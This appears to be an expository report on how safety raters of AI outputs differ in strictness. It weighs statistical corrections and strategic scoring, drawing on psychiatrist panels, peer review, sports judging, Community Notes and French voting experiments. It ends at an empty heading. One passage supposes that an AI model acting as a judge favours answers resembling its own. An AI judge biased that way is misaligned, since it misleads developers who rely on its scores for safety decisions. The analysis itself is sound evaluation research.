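Aroyo and colleagues collected conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. These conversations are a useful starting point for seeing how real safety raters differ. For the set of 350 conversations, raters, all in the United States, answered 16 questions about possible harms with "yes", "no" or "unsure". A single "yes" made the rating "unsafe". After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, 104 remained. About 60% of their ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

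In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of all conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. If the two groups had been equally strict, these two figures should have been about the same, so most of the disagreement looks like a difference in strictness.

Some of the gap between the crowd and the experts may come from the majority rule, which labels a conversation "safe" even if 40% of the raters call it unsafe. A lower cut-off for "unsafe" would probably bring the crowd closer to the experts. Adding raters would hardly change the result, since each conversation already had 104. Labels like these can't show differences in spread, because raters can't use them to express how large a difference is.

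Raters also often disagree when they use a graded scale. Zhang and Çöltekin examined about 106,000 comments that people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4, mostly with five ratings each. Raters disagreed on the score for about 85% of the comments. Because different people rated different comments, disagreement on a comment may reflect differences in strictness as much as differences of opinion about it.

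### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In the study by Jafari and colleagues, all three psychiatrists scored every answer, so their scores can be compared more closely. The last column of the table gives the reliability of a single rater's scores (the intraclass correlation). This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. The rest comes from differences between raters and from other errors. Jafari and colleagues count anything below 0.40 as poor.

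| Scale | Psychiatrist 1 | Psychiatrist 2 | Psychiatrist 3 | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking limits | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Practical next steps | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
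| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the reliability, but only to between 0.223 and 0.556.

This measure counts differences in strictness as error, although they cancel out when we choose among outputs. Low reliability is therefore always bad for a threshold decision, but not necessarily for a choice.

The scale for marking limits has the lowest reliability and the largest gap between two psychiatrists' averages, 1.69 points. The three averages have a standard deviation of 0.9, which would be more than two points on a scale from 0 to 10. Much of the disagreement is thus about strictness. The psychiatrists also differ in how much they vary their scores, since Psychiatrist 3 gave nearly every answer a 2. Those 2s would lower the average of almost every answer, which would matter in a threshold decision. In a choice among answers,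 they would usually have no effect, leaving the decision to the other two psychiatrists.

Jafari and colleagues think the disagreement on this scale goes further. They also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance, and got −0.203. They take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others tended to score low. But a difference in strictness alone can make alpha negative. If one rater gives three answers 4, 5 and 4, and another gives them 2, 3 and 2, they agree perfectly on the order, yet alpha is −0.36. The reliability of 0.087 also counts against their reading, because it can be positive only if the psychiatrists' scores on average rose and fell together, however weakly.

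For active listening, by contrast, the three psychiatrists' averages are within 0.4 points of one another, so strictness explains little of the disagreement, but the reliability is still only 0.295. The psychiatrists mostly disagreed about which answers were better, and that does affect a choice among outputs. Some of that disagreement may have been inconsistency rather than a difference of opinion. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so there is no way to check whether they would have given the same score again.

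### Strictness that changes with the question

A rater's strictness can also vary from one question to another. In the table, Psychiatrist 3 gave the lowest scores for marking limits and empathy, but the highest on the two harm scales. Under the printed definitions, a 5 on those scales means no foreseeable harm or no harmful content, so Psychiatrist 3 was the most lenient about harm.

Jafari and colleagues read the same scores the other way, as a sign that Psychiatrist 3 saw the most harm. The printed definitions are probably the better guide, since all the averages on these scales are close to 4 or above. Averages that high are plausible if 5 means harmless, but would be alarming if it meant the most harmful. If one rater had used the scale upside down, their a would be negative, and adding the scores would count that rater's warnings as reassurance.

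Overall averages hide these differences. Psychiatrists 2 and 3 averaged 3.76 and 3.64 across all eight scales, but Psychiatrist 3 was 1.41 points lower on marking limits and about 0.8 points higher on both harm scales. A correction that used one value of b for each person would miss almost all of this.

Combining the eight scales into a single safety score would also come close to counting the same judgement twice, because the psychiatrists' scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91.

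Disagreement also varied with the topic. Jafari and colleagues measured it as mean absolute deviation, the average distance between the raters' scores and their mean. It was 0.602 for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention-deficit disorder. The gap between suicidal thoughts and attention-deficit disorder was small, at 0.137 points, but is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256).

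Disagreement also varied with the chatbot that wrote the answer. On the scale for marking limits, it was 0.921 for answers from GPT-5 and 0.758 for those from Grok-4. If each rater had simply scored higher or lower than the others by a fixed amount, disagreement would have been the same for every topic and chatbot. Differences in strictness are therefore more likely to cancel when a panel compares several drafts from one chatbot to one prompt than when it compares answers from different chatbots or on different topics.

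### When the steps of the scale stop meaning more harm

Mishra and colleagues tested whether higher scores from different groups of people correspond to more serious violations. In their first dataset, crowd raters scored the harm in AI-generated images and their prompts from 0 to 4, and experts with written guidelines labelled the same items safe or unsafe. The researchers grouped the crowd raters by ethnicity, age and gender.

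One of the two tests checks whether the items that a group scored 2 were more often unsafe, according to the experts, than those it scored 1, and so on for each step of the scale up to 4. The other checks more broadly whether unsafe items got higher scores than safe ones.

The Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the first test but about as well as the others on the second. For East Asian raters as a whole, the share of items the experts considered unsafe did not rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3. These raters could separate safe items from unsafe ones, but their middle scores did not rank items by severity the way the experts' labels did.

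A difference in strictness or spread can't fully explain this, since neither changes how a rater orders the items. But it could explain part of a low result on the first test, because groups get the highest marks only if the line between safe and unsafe falls in the middle of the scale.

The results also depended on the standard of comparison. When Mishra and colleagues compared each group with the rest of the crowd instead of the experts, the groups of Black raters did worst on both tests. They suggest that the crowd's judgement may miss kinds of harm that historically marginalised groups notice, and that the experts' guidelines may cover these harms better. A group whose order differs from the majority's may therefore be noticing real harm, and they warn against using the tests to exclude such groups.

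The second dataset contained 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity. Groups of raters for whom religion was important did worse on the step-by-step test, and groups aged 18 to 24 did best on the two tests combined.

Adding up scores treats every step of the scale as equal. On a scale from 0 to 4, a rise from 1 to 3 moves the total by half the scale's length. If a group's scores of 1, 2 and 3 don't reflect increasing severity by the developer's chosen standard, shifting and stretching the scores can't fix the problem, because their order stays the same.

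## Can ratings be corrected for strict and lenient raters?

If a developer knew every rater's a and b, they could correct each score by subtracting b and dividing by a. But the developer has only the scores, and a low average may come from a strict rater or from a bad batch of outputs, so every correction needs a way to tell these apart.

### Subtracting each rater's mean

The simplest correction subtracts a rater's average from each of their scores. It assumes that all raters received equally safe outputs on average, so any difference between their averages must be due to strictness. The assumption holds if everyone scored the same outputs, but then strictness already cancels out when comparing them. The correction matters when raters score different outputs, and in that case the assumption can fail.

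Subtracting each rater's mean score is useless for a threshold decision. Every rater's corrected scores average zero, so ten dangerous outputs get the same average as ten safe ones.

Conferences that review scientific papers have tried such corrections. Their reviewers typically score only one to six papers each (Ding, Kamath and colleagues, 2022, *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review*). John Langford, program chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful" (quoted in Wang and Shah, 2018, *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*). He thought this was because the papers each reviewer received differed in quality much more than the reviewers differed in strictness.

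Figures for another conference, NeurIPS 2014, support this. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) reports that the variance in strictness between reviewers was 0.19 times the variance in quality between papers, and that the variance of the remaining error in each score was 1.01 times as large. Suppose papers go to reviewers at random and each reviewer scores m of them. Subtracting the means then makes scores correlate better with quality only if

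m > (1 + 0.19 + 1.01) / 0.19 ≈ 11.6

With five papers per reviewer, the correlation between a single score and the paper's quality falls from 0.67 to 0.63. With 50 papers it would rise to 0.70.

A more cautious correction subtracts only part of the gap between a reviewer's mean and the overall mean. Using the same figures, the best estimate of a reviewer's strictness is about a third of that gap after five papers and about four fifths after 50. Safety raters can each score hundreds of outputs, as the three psychiatrists did, so a shortage of scores is less of a problem.

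### Dividing by the standard deviation, or stretching the scale

Dividing the result by the rater's standard deviation also removes differences in spread. But it makes every rater's scores vary equally, even if some raters saw larger differences between outputs than others. Suppose one rater gives nine outputs an 8 and the tenth a 0, because it contains a serious hazard. Another gives nine outputs an 8 and the tenth a 7, because of a slightly careless phrase. The first rater's standard deviation is 2.4 and the second's is 0.3, so after the correction both have nine scores of 0.33 and one of −3, and the hazard counts the same as the careless phrase.

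Stretching each rater's scores to fill the scale has the same effect here, turning both sets into nine 10s and a 0.

### An output that both raters scored

If raters score some of the same outputs, a developer can estimate how strict each rater is without assuming that their batches were equally good. For example, Rater 1 might score outputs X and Y, and Rater 2 might score Y and Z.

| | X | Y | Z |
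|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 4 | 6 | – |
| Rater 2 | – | 3 | 5 |
| Average, uncorrected | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Corrected to Rater 1's standard | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Corrected to Rater 2's standard | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Corrected to the average standard | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Rater 2 scored Y three points lower than Rater 1 did. An additive correction treats this difference as strictness and adds three points to both of Rater 2's scores, which raises Z from 5 to 8. Subtracting each rater's mean from their scores would have put Z only two points above X instead of four, because that method doesn't use the evidence from Y that Rater 2 had the better batch.

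The last three rows give the same order of outputs and the same gaps between them, so any of them can be used to choose among outputs. They differ on whether Z passes a threshold of 7. Y shows only that the raters' standards differ by three points, so the developer still has to decide whose standard the threshold refers to.

### Reference outputs with agreed scores

Reference outputs can settle that question. The developer chooses some outputs, agrees on their scores in advance and has every rater score them. Two are enough to estimate both strictness and spread if the rater makes no random errors. For example, if the agreed scores are 2 and 8 and a rater gives 1 and 4, then a = 0.5 and b = 0, so a 3 from this rater means a 6. Random errors make more references necessary. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, an estimate of strictness is typically off by 0.5 points with four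 references and by 0.2 points with 25.

*Rating the Raters* uses this method to compare AI models with people. It uses 70 social media comments as reference points, each with more than 200 human ratings for various aspects of hatefulness. With the human results for these comments held fixed, all nine AI models in the main comparison called comments hateful more readily than the median human rater.

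A rater's past work can serve a similar purpose. Ding and colleagues assume that a conference already knows how strict its reviewers have been elsewhere. They point out that using this knowledge can reveal who reviewed which paper. If the conference accepts a paper with a lukewarm review, an outsider who knows that one possible reviewer is strict and the other lenient can guess that the strict one wrote it. A developer that promises its raters anonymity and publishes their scores alongside its decisions would have the same problem.

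### Item response models

Item response models come from educational testing, where they separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The many-facet Rasch model adds the strictness of the examiner. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, recommend it for human ratings of AI outputs. In its basic form, the model gives the odds that a rater chooses score k rather than the score just below it:

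log( P(k) / P(k − 1) ) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

| Term | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| θ | The quality of the output, such as its safety |
| δ | How hard it is to score well on this question, if raters answer several about each output |
| ρ | The rater's strictness |
| τₖ | How hard it is to move up from score k − 1 to score k |

Suppose a rater of average strictness (ρ = 0) is equally likely to give an output a 7 or an 8. For a stricter rater with ρ = 1, the odds of an 8 rather than a 7 are e⁻¹, or about 0.37 to 1. When this rater gives one of those two scores, it is an 8 about 27% of the time.

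The partial credit model lets the thresholds τₖ vary by question or, if the developer substitutes raters for questions, by rater. This captures differences in how widely raters spread their scores, as well as more irregular habits. For example, a rater who avoids both ends of the scale has a low threshold for leaving the bottom score and a high one for reaching the top.

These models have an advantage over the simpler corrections because they don't assume that the steps of the scale are equal. Treating ordered categories as evenly spaced numbers distorts estimates in a way that more data can't fix, according to research by Liddell and Kruschke cited in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026). The models also allow for the ends of the scale, so they treat a 10 from a lenient rater as only weak evidence that the output is better than one with a 9.

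The formula shows why raters must overlap. If five raters score only the first batch of outputs and five others score only the second, we could add 1 to θ for every output in the second batch and 1 to ρ for every rater who scored it, and all the probabilities would stay the same. The second batch may be safer or its raters more lenient, and we can't tell which from the data. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore warn that collecting several ratings per output isn't enough if separate groups of raters score separate sets of outputs. In the example, we can compare X with Z only because Y links them.

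Even if every rater scores every output, adding the same number to every output's safety (θ) and every rater's strictness (ρ) leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. Analysts usually handle this by setting the raters' average strictness to zero. An item response model without reference outputs therefore can't show that a whole panel is too lenient.

### Results on real ratings

In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) applied the partial credit model to harm ratings. Veterinary professionals, students and recent graduates read 4,986 claims from AI answers to veterinary questions. They scored how much harm could result if a claim was wrong and a vet acted on it, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm). Three annotators scored each claim, with only moderate agreement. Kartáč and colleagues chose this model over simple averaging because averaging treats annotators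 as equivalent.

The model gave each annotator their own thresholds between scores. Most annotators had similar overall sensitivity to harm but differed a lot in where they moved from one score to the next, so subtracting each annotator's mean score would have missed much of the difference. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability was 0.99 for the annotator estimates, each based on a great many scores, and 0.76 for the claim estimates, each based on only three.

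Kartáč and colleagues also found that the annotators' scores varied about as much as the model predicted. These findings are good reasons to believe that the annotators consistently kept to different standards, but they aren't evidence that the adjusted scores are closer to the true potential for harm than plain averages would be. Testing that would require claims whose potential for harm is known.

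In Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's own example, correcting the ratings changed which AI model scored highest. They reanalysed 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities. The summaries came from 19 sources, including AI models and human writers. By raw averages, a model called T5 scored highest among the AI models, above the human writers but below a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback outscored both T5 and the human writers.

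Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw ranking was misleading, but there are reasons to doubt the corrected one. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so their strictness should largely have cancelled out in the raw averages. The model was fitted to each source separately, so a rater could be estimated as strict for one source and lenient for another, and it isn't clear that the 19 sets of estimates share a zero point. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish couldn't estimate a version that covered all the sources together, and they describe the analysis as a proof of concept.

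### When strictness isn't stable

All these corrections estimate a rater's strictness from some outputs and apply it to others, which works only if the rater is equally strict about both. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that even advanced models usually assume constant strictness, and that they don't account for the order in which a rater sees the items.

*Rating the Raters* found both assumptions wrong for AI raters. In 30 of 90 combinations of model and question, the model rated comments as significantly more or less hateful than its overall strictness predicted. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models rated comments as significantly less hateful. For one of them, the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer fell by nearly half. Strictness also depended on whom a comment attacked. All nine models rated comments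 about Muslims as more hateful than their overall strictness predicted.

An analyst can add a term for each combination of rater and question, or rater and topic, but needs enough ratings to estimate each one. Correcting for the psychiatrist who was strictest about marking limits and most lenient about harm would require at least two terms.

### Manipulating the correction

The corrections also assume that raters are sincere. Suppose Rater 2 really judged Y to be a 6 but reported a 3. Rater 2's honest scores, 6 for Y and 5 for Z, would have matched Rater 1's standard and needed no correction. Y would have been the best output, and Z would have failed a threshold of 7. With the false 3, Rater 2 again appears to be three points too strict, so the correction raises Z from 5 to 8, although Z's score was honest. Z now passes the threshold and beats Y.

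The lie leaves Y's corrected score at 6. Rater 2 could also lower Z's corrected score to 2 by giving Y a 9, which would make Rater 2 look lenient. Without a correction, Rater 2 could change Z's average only by misreporting Z, and anyone who reviewed that rating could challenge it. With the correction, a reviewer who looks only at Z sees Rater 2's honest rating of 5.

A single false rating distorts the estimate of a rater's strictness less when raters share more outputs. If they share ten, misreporting one by three points shifts the estimate by only 0.3 points. But a rater who marks down all ten by three points shifts it by the full three.

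Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, makes this kind of correction. Volunteers rate notes that other volunteers attach to misleading posts. The system models each rating as the sum of an overall average, the rater's leniency, the note's quality and a term for how well the note fits the rater's viewpoint. It shows a note publicly if the estimated quality is above a fixed threshold. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gaming Consensus* that attackers could gain extra influence by first building a history of harsh ratings, as Rater 2 does with Y.

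They didn't measure that effect, but they simulated an attack on the correction for viewpoint. The attackers first rate other notes so that their accounts appear to have different viewpoints, then use all the accounts to support the same note. With fewer than ten extra ratings, the attackers could raise as many as 10.7% of the notes with below-median quality scores above the threshold. The simulation left out X's other safeguards.

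Selvam and colleagues also found that rating a note "not helpful" can raise its score. The system in effect fits a line to the ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints, and takes the line's height at the neutral point as the note's quality. If the note's supporters are all moderately to one side, a "not helpful" rating from someone further out on the same side tilts the line so that it is higher at the neutral point.

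### Hidden references and random assignment

Reference outputs don't prevent Rater 2's trick if raters can recognise them. Rater 2 could mark down every reference, look strict and have all their other scores raised. If the references are mixed in with ordinary outputs and look the same, Rater 2 can appear strict only by marking everything down, including Z, and the correction just cancels that out. But Rater 2 can still give Z an 8 instead of a 5, and nobody can detect that from their scores on other outputs.

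Random assignment makes such lies harder to target, because raters can't choose which outputs they score. X adopted a version of it in response to the simulated attack. The system now also calculates a note's score from only the ratings it requested, and withholds the note if this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X asked 1% of contributors to rate each note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts. A developer with a panel of ten gets much less protection, because a rater with a stake in an output has a good chance of being asked to score it.

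For honest raters, random assignment has another benefit. Wang and Shah consider two raters who each score one of two outputs, with no overlap. Their standards may differ in any way at all, as long as each rater gives better outputs higher scores. Choosing the output with the higher score can then be no better than tossing a coin. Wang and Shah prove that a rule with some randomness in it always does better, provided chance decides who scores which output. If the scores differ by d, the rule picks the higher-scoring output with probability

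½ × (1 + d / (1 + d))

Suppose output A is really a 6 and B a 5, and one of the two raters is lenient and adds three points to every score. If the lenient rater gets A, the scores are 9 and 5, and the rule picks A 90% of the time. If the lenient rater gets B, the scores are 6 and 8, and the rule picks A about 17% of the time. If the two assignments are equally likely, it picks A about 53% of the time overall. The rule does better than chance because the gap between the scores is larger when the lenient rater gets the better output. It is interesting mainly as proof that scores contain more information than rankings, even when nothing is known about the raters' standards. In this example, having both raters score both outputs would give the right answer every time.

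### A strict rater or a better one

Suppose a panel rates ten outputs for safety. One member, a chemist, spots real dangers in five of them and gives those a 0 and the rest a 9. Everyone else gives all ten a 9. The chemist's average is 4.5, which is 4.5 points below everyone else's. An additive correction adds 4.5 to each of the chemist's scores, so the five warnings rise from 0 to a middling 4.5. An item response model would also classify the chemist as strict.

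Giving more weight to reliable raters could make this worse. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes weighting raters by how closely their ratings follow the estimated quality of notes. In simulated attacks, this substantially reduced how far coordinated raters could move a note's score. But when the estimate of quality comes mostly from people who have missed a danger, the one person who noticed it looks unreliable and gets less weight.

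The scores alone can't show that the chemist is right, but reference outputs with confirmed dangers can. The chemist would score them correctly and the others wouldn't, so the others' scores would need correcting.

The psychiatrists' disagreement is harder to resolve because there may be nothing comparable to check it against. Jafari and colleagues note that psychiatry mostly relies on patients' reports, observed behaviour and expert consensus rather than biological tests, and that the effects of a chatbot's answer may take months or years to appear. They also cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance. Without an independent check, the agreed score for a reference answer would be another expert opinion.

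Correcting peer review scores has a similar limit. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) argues that conferences can use reviewers' past scores to help identify those who are unusually strict or lenient, but not to reconcile the criteria of different research areas.

Unlike item response models, the tests by Mishra and colleagues don't assume that all raters share one underlying scale. They rely instead on an outside reference, such as labels based on written guidelines. Correcting scores towards the guidelines would make sense if a developer wants to apply its own policy to more outputs, but if it wants to know what different people consider safe, the correction would remove the differences the ratings were meant to record.

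## Do raters score strategically in practice?

A developer can't tell from the scores alone whether a rater is strict or is marking an output down on purpose, so it matters how often raters do the latter. In Smith's strategic elections, every voter exaggerates as much as the scale allows. Studies of sports judges and voters suggest that real exaggeration is often much milder, though people whose pay depends on the result may misreport almost routinely. None of these studies directly measured strategic scoring by people who rate AI outputs for safety, so applying their findings to safety panels is an extrapolation.

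### Who has a reason to shade a score

A developer's own employees have the clearest motive to score strategically, because high scores help their product get released. A rival's employees would gain from low scores. Both need to know whose output they are scoring, and they may recognise a model's style even if nobody tells them. In a threshold decision they don't need to know the other scores, since a 10 always helps an output pass and a 0 always hurts its chances. Raters need to know more when the decision is a choice among outputs. In the three-rater example, Rater 1 had to know that B was the output to beat.

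Contractors may not care which output wins, but they care about being hired again. If a developer judges them by how often they agree with others, they benefit from giving the scores they expect everyone else to give. OpenAI's soft cut-off of 75% agreement for InstructGPT raters gave applicants a reason to guess the researchers' opinions, whether or not anyone acted on it. The contractor isn't trying to change the result, so this doesn't meet the earlier definition of strategic scoring, but it can do as much harm. Suppose nine of ten raters miss a hazard and score the output 9. If the tenth notices it but also writes a 9 to fit in, the developer loses a warning that could have been reason enough to withhold the output.

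Advocates for a cause may want a stricter or looser standard for a whole topic, such as medical advice. Many of them will sincerely believe their scores.

An AI model acting as a judge might favour answers that resemble its own. That would be a bias, but calling it strategic would require evidence that the model scores differently when its score affects the outcome. A developer who runs the same model ten times still gets ten judges with the same bias, which has the same effect as ten judges agreeing to favour those answers.

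### Telling strategy from error and conviction

Suppose one rater gives an output a 0 and everyone else gives it an 8. Several explanations fit, but they predict different behaviour in other circumstances.

| Reason for the 0 | The rater scores the output again | The rater doesn't know who made it | The rater knows the score won't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Probably a different score | No systematic change | No systematic change |
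| Bias against the developer | Low again | Higher | Still low |
| Sincere belief that it is dangerous | Low again | Still low | Still low |
| Strategy against the developer | Low again | Higher | Higher |

Asking repeated questions is the easiest of these tests to run. In *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (2017), Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues had French voters fill in two experimental ballots during the 2012 presidential election, one for approval voting and one for evaluative (range) voting, in which they graded the candidates. Voters were inconsistent if they approved of one candidate but gave a higher grade to another they hadn't approved. Fewer than 4% were inconsistent with three possible grades, compared with 8.9% on a scale from 0 to 20. These voters had no obvious motive to contradict themselves, so a long scale probably produces some odd scores by accident.

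A sincere extreme view is harder to rule out. The psychiatrist who gave nearly every answer a 2 for marking limits explained the standard behind those grades in an interview. A rater trying to drag the average down would have done better to give the lowest possible grade.

Another test is to show raters the other scores. Suppose an output needs an average of 7 to be released, and nine raters have given it an average of 6.8. A tenth rater thinks it deserves an 8, which would bring the average to 6.92. After seeing the other scores, a strategic rater who wants the output released would give it a 9, raising the average to 7.02. A rater who treated the other scores as evidence would move down towards 6.8. If a rater repeatedly moves away from the group just far enough to change the outcome, strategy is the most likely explanation.

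When a developer knows a rater's interests in advance, ordinary scoring records can reveal favouritism:

favouritism = (rater's score − other raters' average, on outputs where the rater has a stake) − (the same difference, on outputs where the rater has none)

The second difference removes the rater's usual strictness. An employee who scores the company's outputs 1.2 points above the rest of the panel, and everyone else's outputs 0.2 points below it, shows favouritism of 1.4 points. We can't tell from this whether the employee is lying or sincerely prefers the company's style.

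### Judges who score their compatriots

International sport suits this comparison because a judge's likely favourites are obvious. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) studied freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks in a long channel of snow, in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*. The judges on each panel all come from different countries, and each scores a run from 0 to 100. The data cover 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs from the 2012/13 to 2023/24 seasons.

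Until the 2018/19 season, the result was the plain average of five scores. In those years, judges gave their compatriots 0.365 points more than the other judges on the same panel did, after allowing for each judge's strictness that season. The difference is about a sixth of the typical spread between judges scoring the same run. If the other four judges are unaffected, it raises the panel's average by 0.07 points out of 100, which matters only in a very close contest.

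Judges also gave their compatriots the highest score on the panel in 28% of runs, whereas unbiased judges would have done so in 20%. Judges might have deliberately given the top score in a tenth of all their compatriots' runs and scored honestly in the rest (10% + 0.2 × 90% = 28%), or nearly all of them might have added a little each time. If a tenth of the scores accounted for all the bias, each would have been inflated by three to four points. A developer who found the same pattern among its raters would want to know which explanation was right, because removing a few dishonest raters would help only if they caused most of the bias.

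Patriotic judges may sincerely prefer their compatriots' performances, so the case for strategy is stronger if their bias changes with the circumstances. Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, found that winter sports judges appeared to vary their bias in response to the stakes, public scrutiny and how subjective the scoring was. The response to subjectivity is the weakest evidence of strategy, because a sincere preference can also influence a score more when the scoring is subjective.

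The freeski figures only partly support the idea that bias rises with the stakes. Before the rules changed, the bias in men's competitions was 0.635 points in finals and 0.214 in qualifying rounds. In women's competitions it was 0.477 and 0.387, a difference of only 0.09. The men's difference is about 0.42 points with a standard error of roughly 0.22, so it is borderline statistically.

Krumer and colleagues report larger biases elsewhere, from 24% of the spread between judges in dressage to 47% in figure skating. In ski jumping, according to Science Norway, the bias of one country's judges was 0.22 points, against a spread of 0.3. Judges from countries that score worse on an index of perceived corruption also favoured their compatriots more. Science Norway suggests that countries differ in how acceptable people find it to bend rules in their own favour, but doesn't conclude that the judges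 were corrupt. If countries do differ in this way, a developer can't assume that a rate of shading measured in one pool of raters applies to another.

Favouritism also occurs outside sport. Krumer and colleagues cite research showing that applicants for research grants are more likely to succeed if they share an affiliation with a panel member. AI safety experts who assess the work of a former employer or close collaborator are in a similar position to those panel members.

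### When other judges join in

Zitzewitz found that ski jumping judges compensated for a colleague's bias, while figure skating judges appeared to trade votes and score in blocs. Mother Jones' *Figure Skating Is Hopelessly Corrupt* (2014) repeats his comparison with a hiring meeting in which one colleague pushes hard for an applicant. The others can resist to keep the process fair, or go along and wonder what they will get in return.

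These reactions also distort the measure of favouritism, which compares a judge with the rest of the panel. Suppose all five judges think a performance deserves an 80.

| Behaviour | Compatriot's score | Average of the other four | Measured favouritism | Panel average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the compatriot adds a point | 81 | 80 | 1 | 80.2 |
| Two others also add a point | 81 | 80.5 | 0.5 | 80.6 |
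| The other four each take off a quarter of a point | 81 | 79.75 | 1.25 | 80 |

Vote trading halves the measured bias but triples the damage. Compensation by the other judges increases the measured bias, even though it removes the damage. To detect trading, an investigator would have to check whether judges from two countries consistently raise the scores of each other's athletes. The same check would work for employees of two AI companies who rate each other's models.

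The way officials choose judges may help explain the difference between the sports. A central body selected the Olympic ski jumping judges and was less likely to choose biased ones, while national federations selected the figure skating judges and were more likely to choose biased ones. A developer that lets its product team pick the safety raters would give them the same incentive to be biased that the federations gave skating judges.

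Figure skating had vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics. In *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, Zitzewitz (2014) noted serious new allegations at the 2014 Games. These allegations don't show how common vote trading was, but they suggest that exposing the earlier scandals had not been enough to restore confidence in the judging.

### When the highest and lowest scores stopped counting

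From the 2018/19 season, freeski officials used six judges, occasionally seven, and discarded the highest and lowest scores before averaging. The judges' bias towards compatriots fell from 0.365 points to 0.125, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Krumer and colleagues conclude that the change made the judges more honest, in addition to removing some biased scores from the result. One possible reason is embarrassment, because the published results show whose scores were discarded.

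The evidence for this is weaker than the two figures suggest, because the fall of 0.240 points has a standard error of 0.168 and so could be due to chance. The bias fell most clearly in men's finals, from 0.635 to 0.105, but barely changed in women's finals, from 0.477 to 0.468.

At about the same time, around the 2019/20 season, officials also introduced an automatic alert for unusually large gaps between scores. Of the 55 judges in the data, 29 worked before the change and 38 after it, so only 12 worked in both periods. Krumer and colleagues show that enlarging the panel from five to six could explain at most a 20% fall in the measured bias, while the estimated fall was 66%. This doesn't rule out the possibility that the new judges or the alert contributed.

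Zitzewitz concluded that ski jumping and figure skating both discarded too many scores, and that this may have contributed to vote trading in skating. A judge whose extreme score won't count has more reason to look for allies.

### Voters with nothing to gain

The French experiments show how people grade when their scores can't affect the outcome. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020, *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*) invited voters at four polling stations to try other ballots just after voting in the first round of the 2017 presidential election. At the two stations in Hérouville, they randomly gave each participant a scale of 0 to 3 or 0 to 5.

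| | Scale 0 to 3 | Scale 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ballots | 350 | 311 |
| Only the highest and lowest grades, for all 11 candidates | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| Only the highest and lowest grades, for the five main candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Used the full length of the scale | 83.5% | 65% |

A fully strategic voter would use only the ends of either scale. Each voter got one of the two scales at random, so both groups should have contained about the same share of such voters. The lower figures, 4.5% for all candidates and 8.7% for the main ones, therefore give a better rough upper limit on fully strategic voting than the higher ones. They don't count people who exaggerated only slightly.

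Some of the voters who used only the ends of the scale were probably sincere. Among those who didn't approve of Marine Le Pen, only 7% gave her a middle grade on either scale. For Emmanuel Macron, the figure was 40% on the shorter scale and 45% on the longer one. Both were serious contenders, so a strategic voter would have had similar reasons to give either a 0. The gap seems more likely to reflect how strongly people disliked each candidate.

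About a third of voters didn't use the full range of the longer scale, nearly always because they gave nobody the top grade. A voter whose grades run from 0 to 3 on that scale has only 60% of the possible influence on the gap between two candidates. Many real voters thus give up influence that Smith's honest range voters always use, which leaves anyone who exaggerates more room to decide the result.

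In the 2012 experiment, voters who used the scale from 0 to 20 also graded the candidates rather than exaggerating to help their favorites. Only 2.9% of their grades were 20s and 41.8% were 0s, counting blanks as 0s, so more than half were in between. French schools mark pupils on the same scale, and voters may have carried over the habit of saving top marks for exceptional work. Safety raters have even more reason to grade sincerely, since their instructions usually ask for an assessment.

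But the participants had already cast their real votes and knew the experiment would not affect the election. Baujard and colleagues expect that voters would behave more strategically if a country adopted range voting, because parties and the media would teach them how to use it. Only a little over half of those who voted at the stations took part, and they may have been unusually interested in expressing themselves.

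### When the best lie is easy to find

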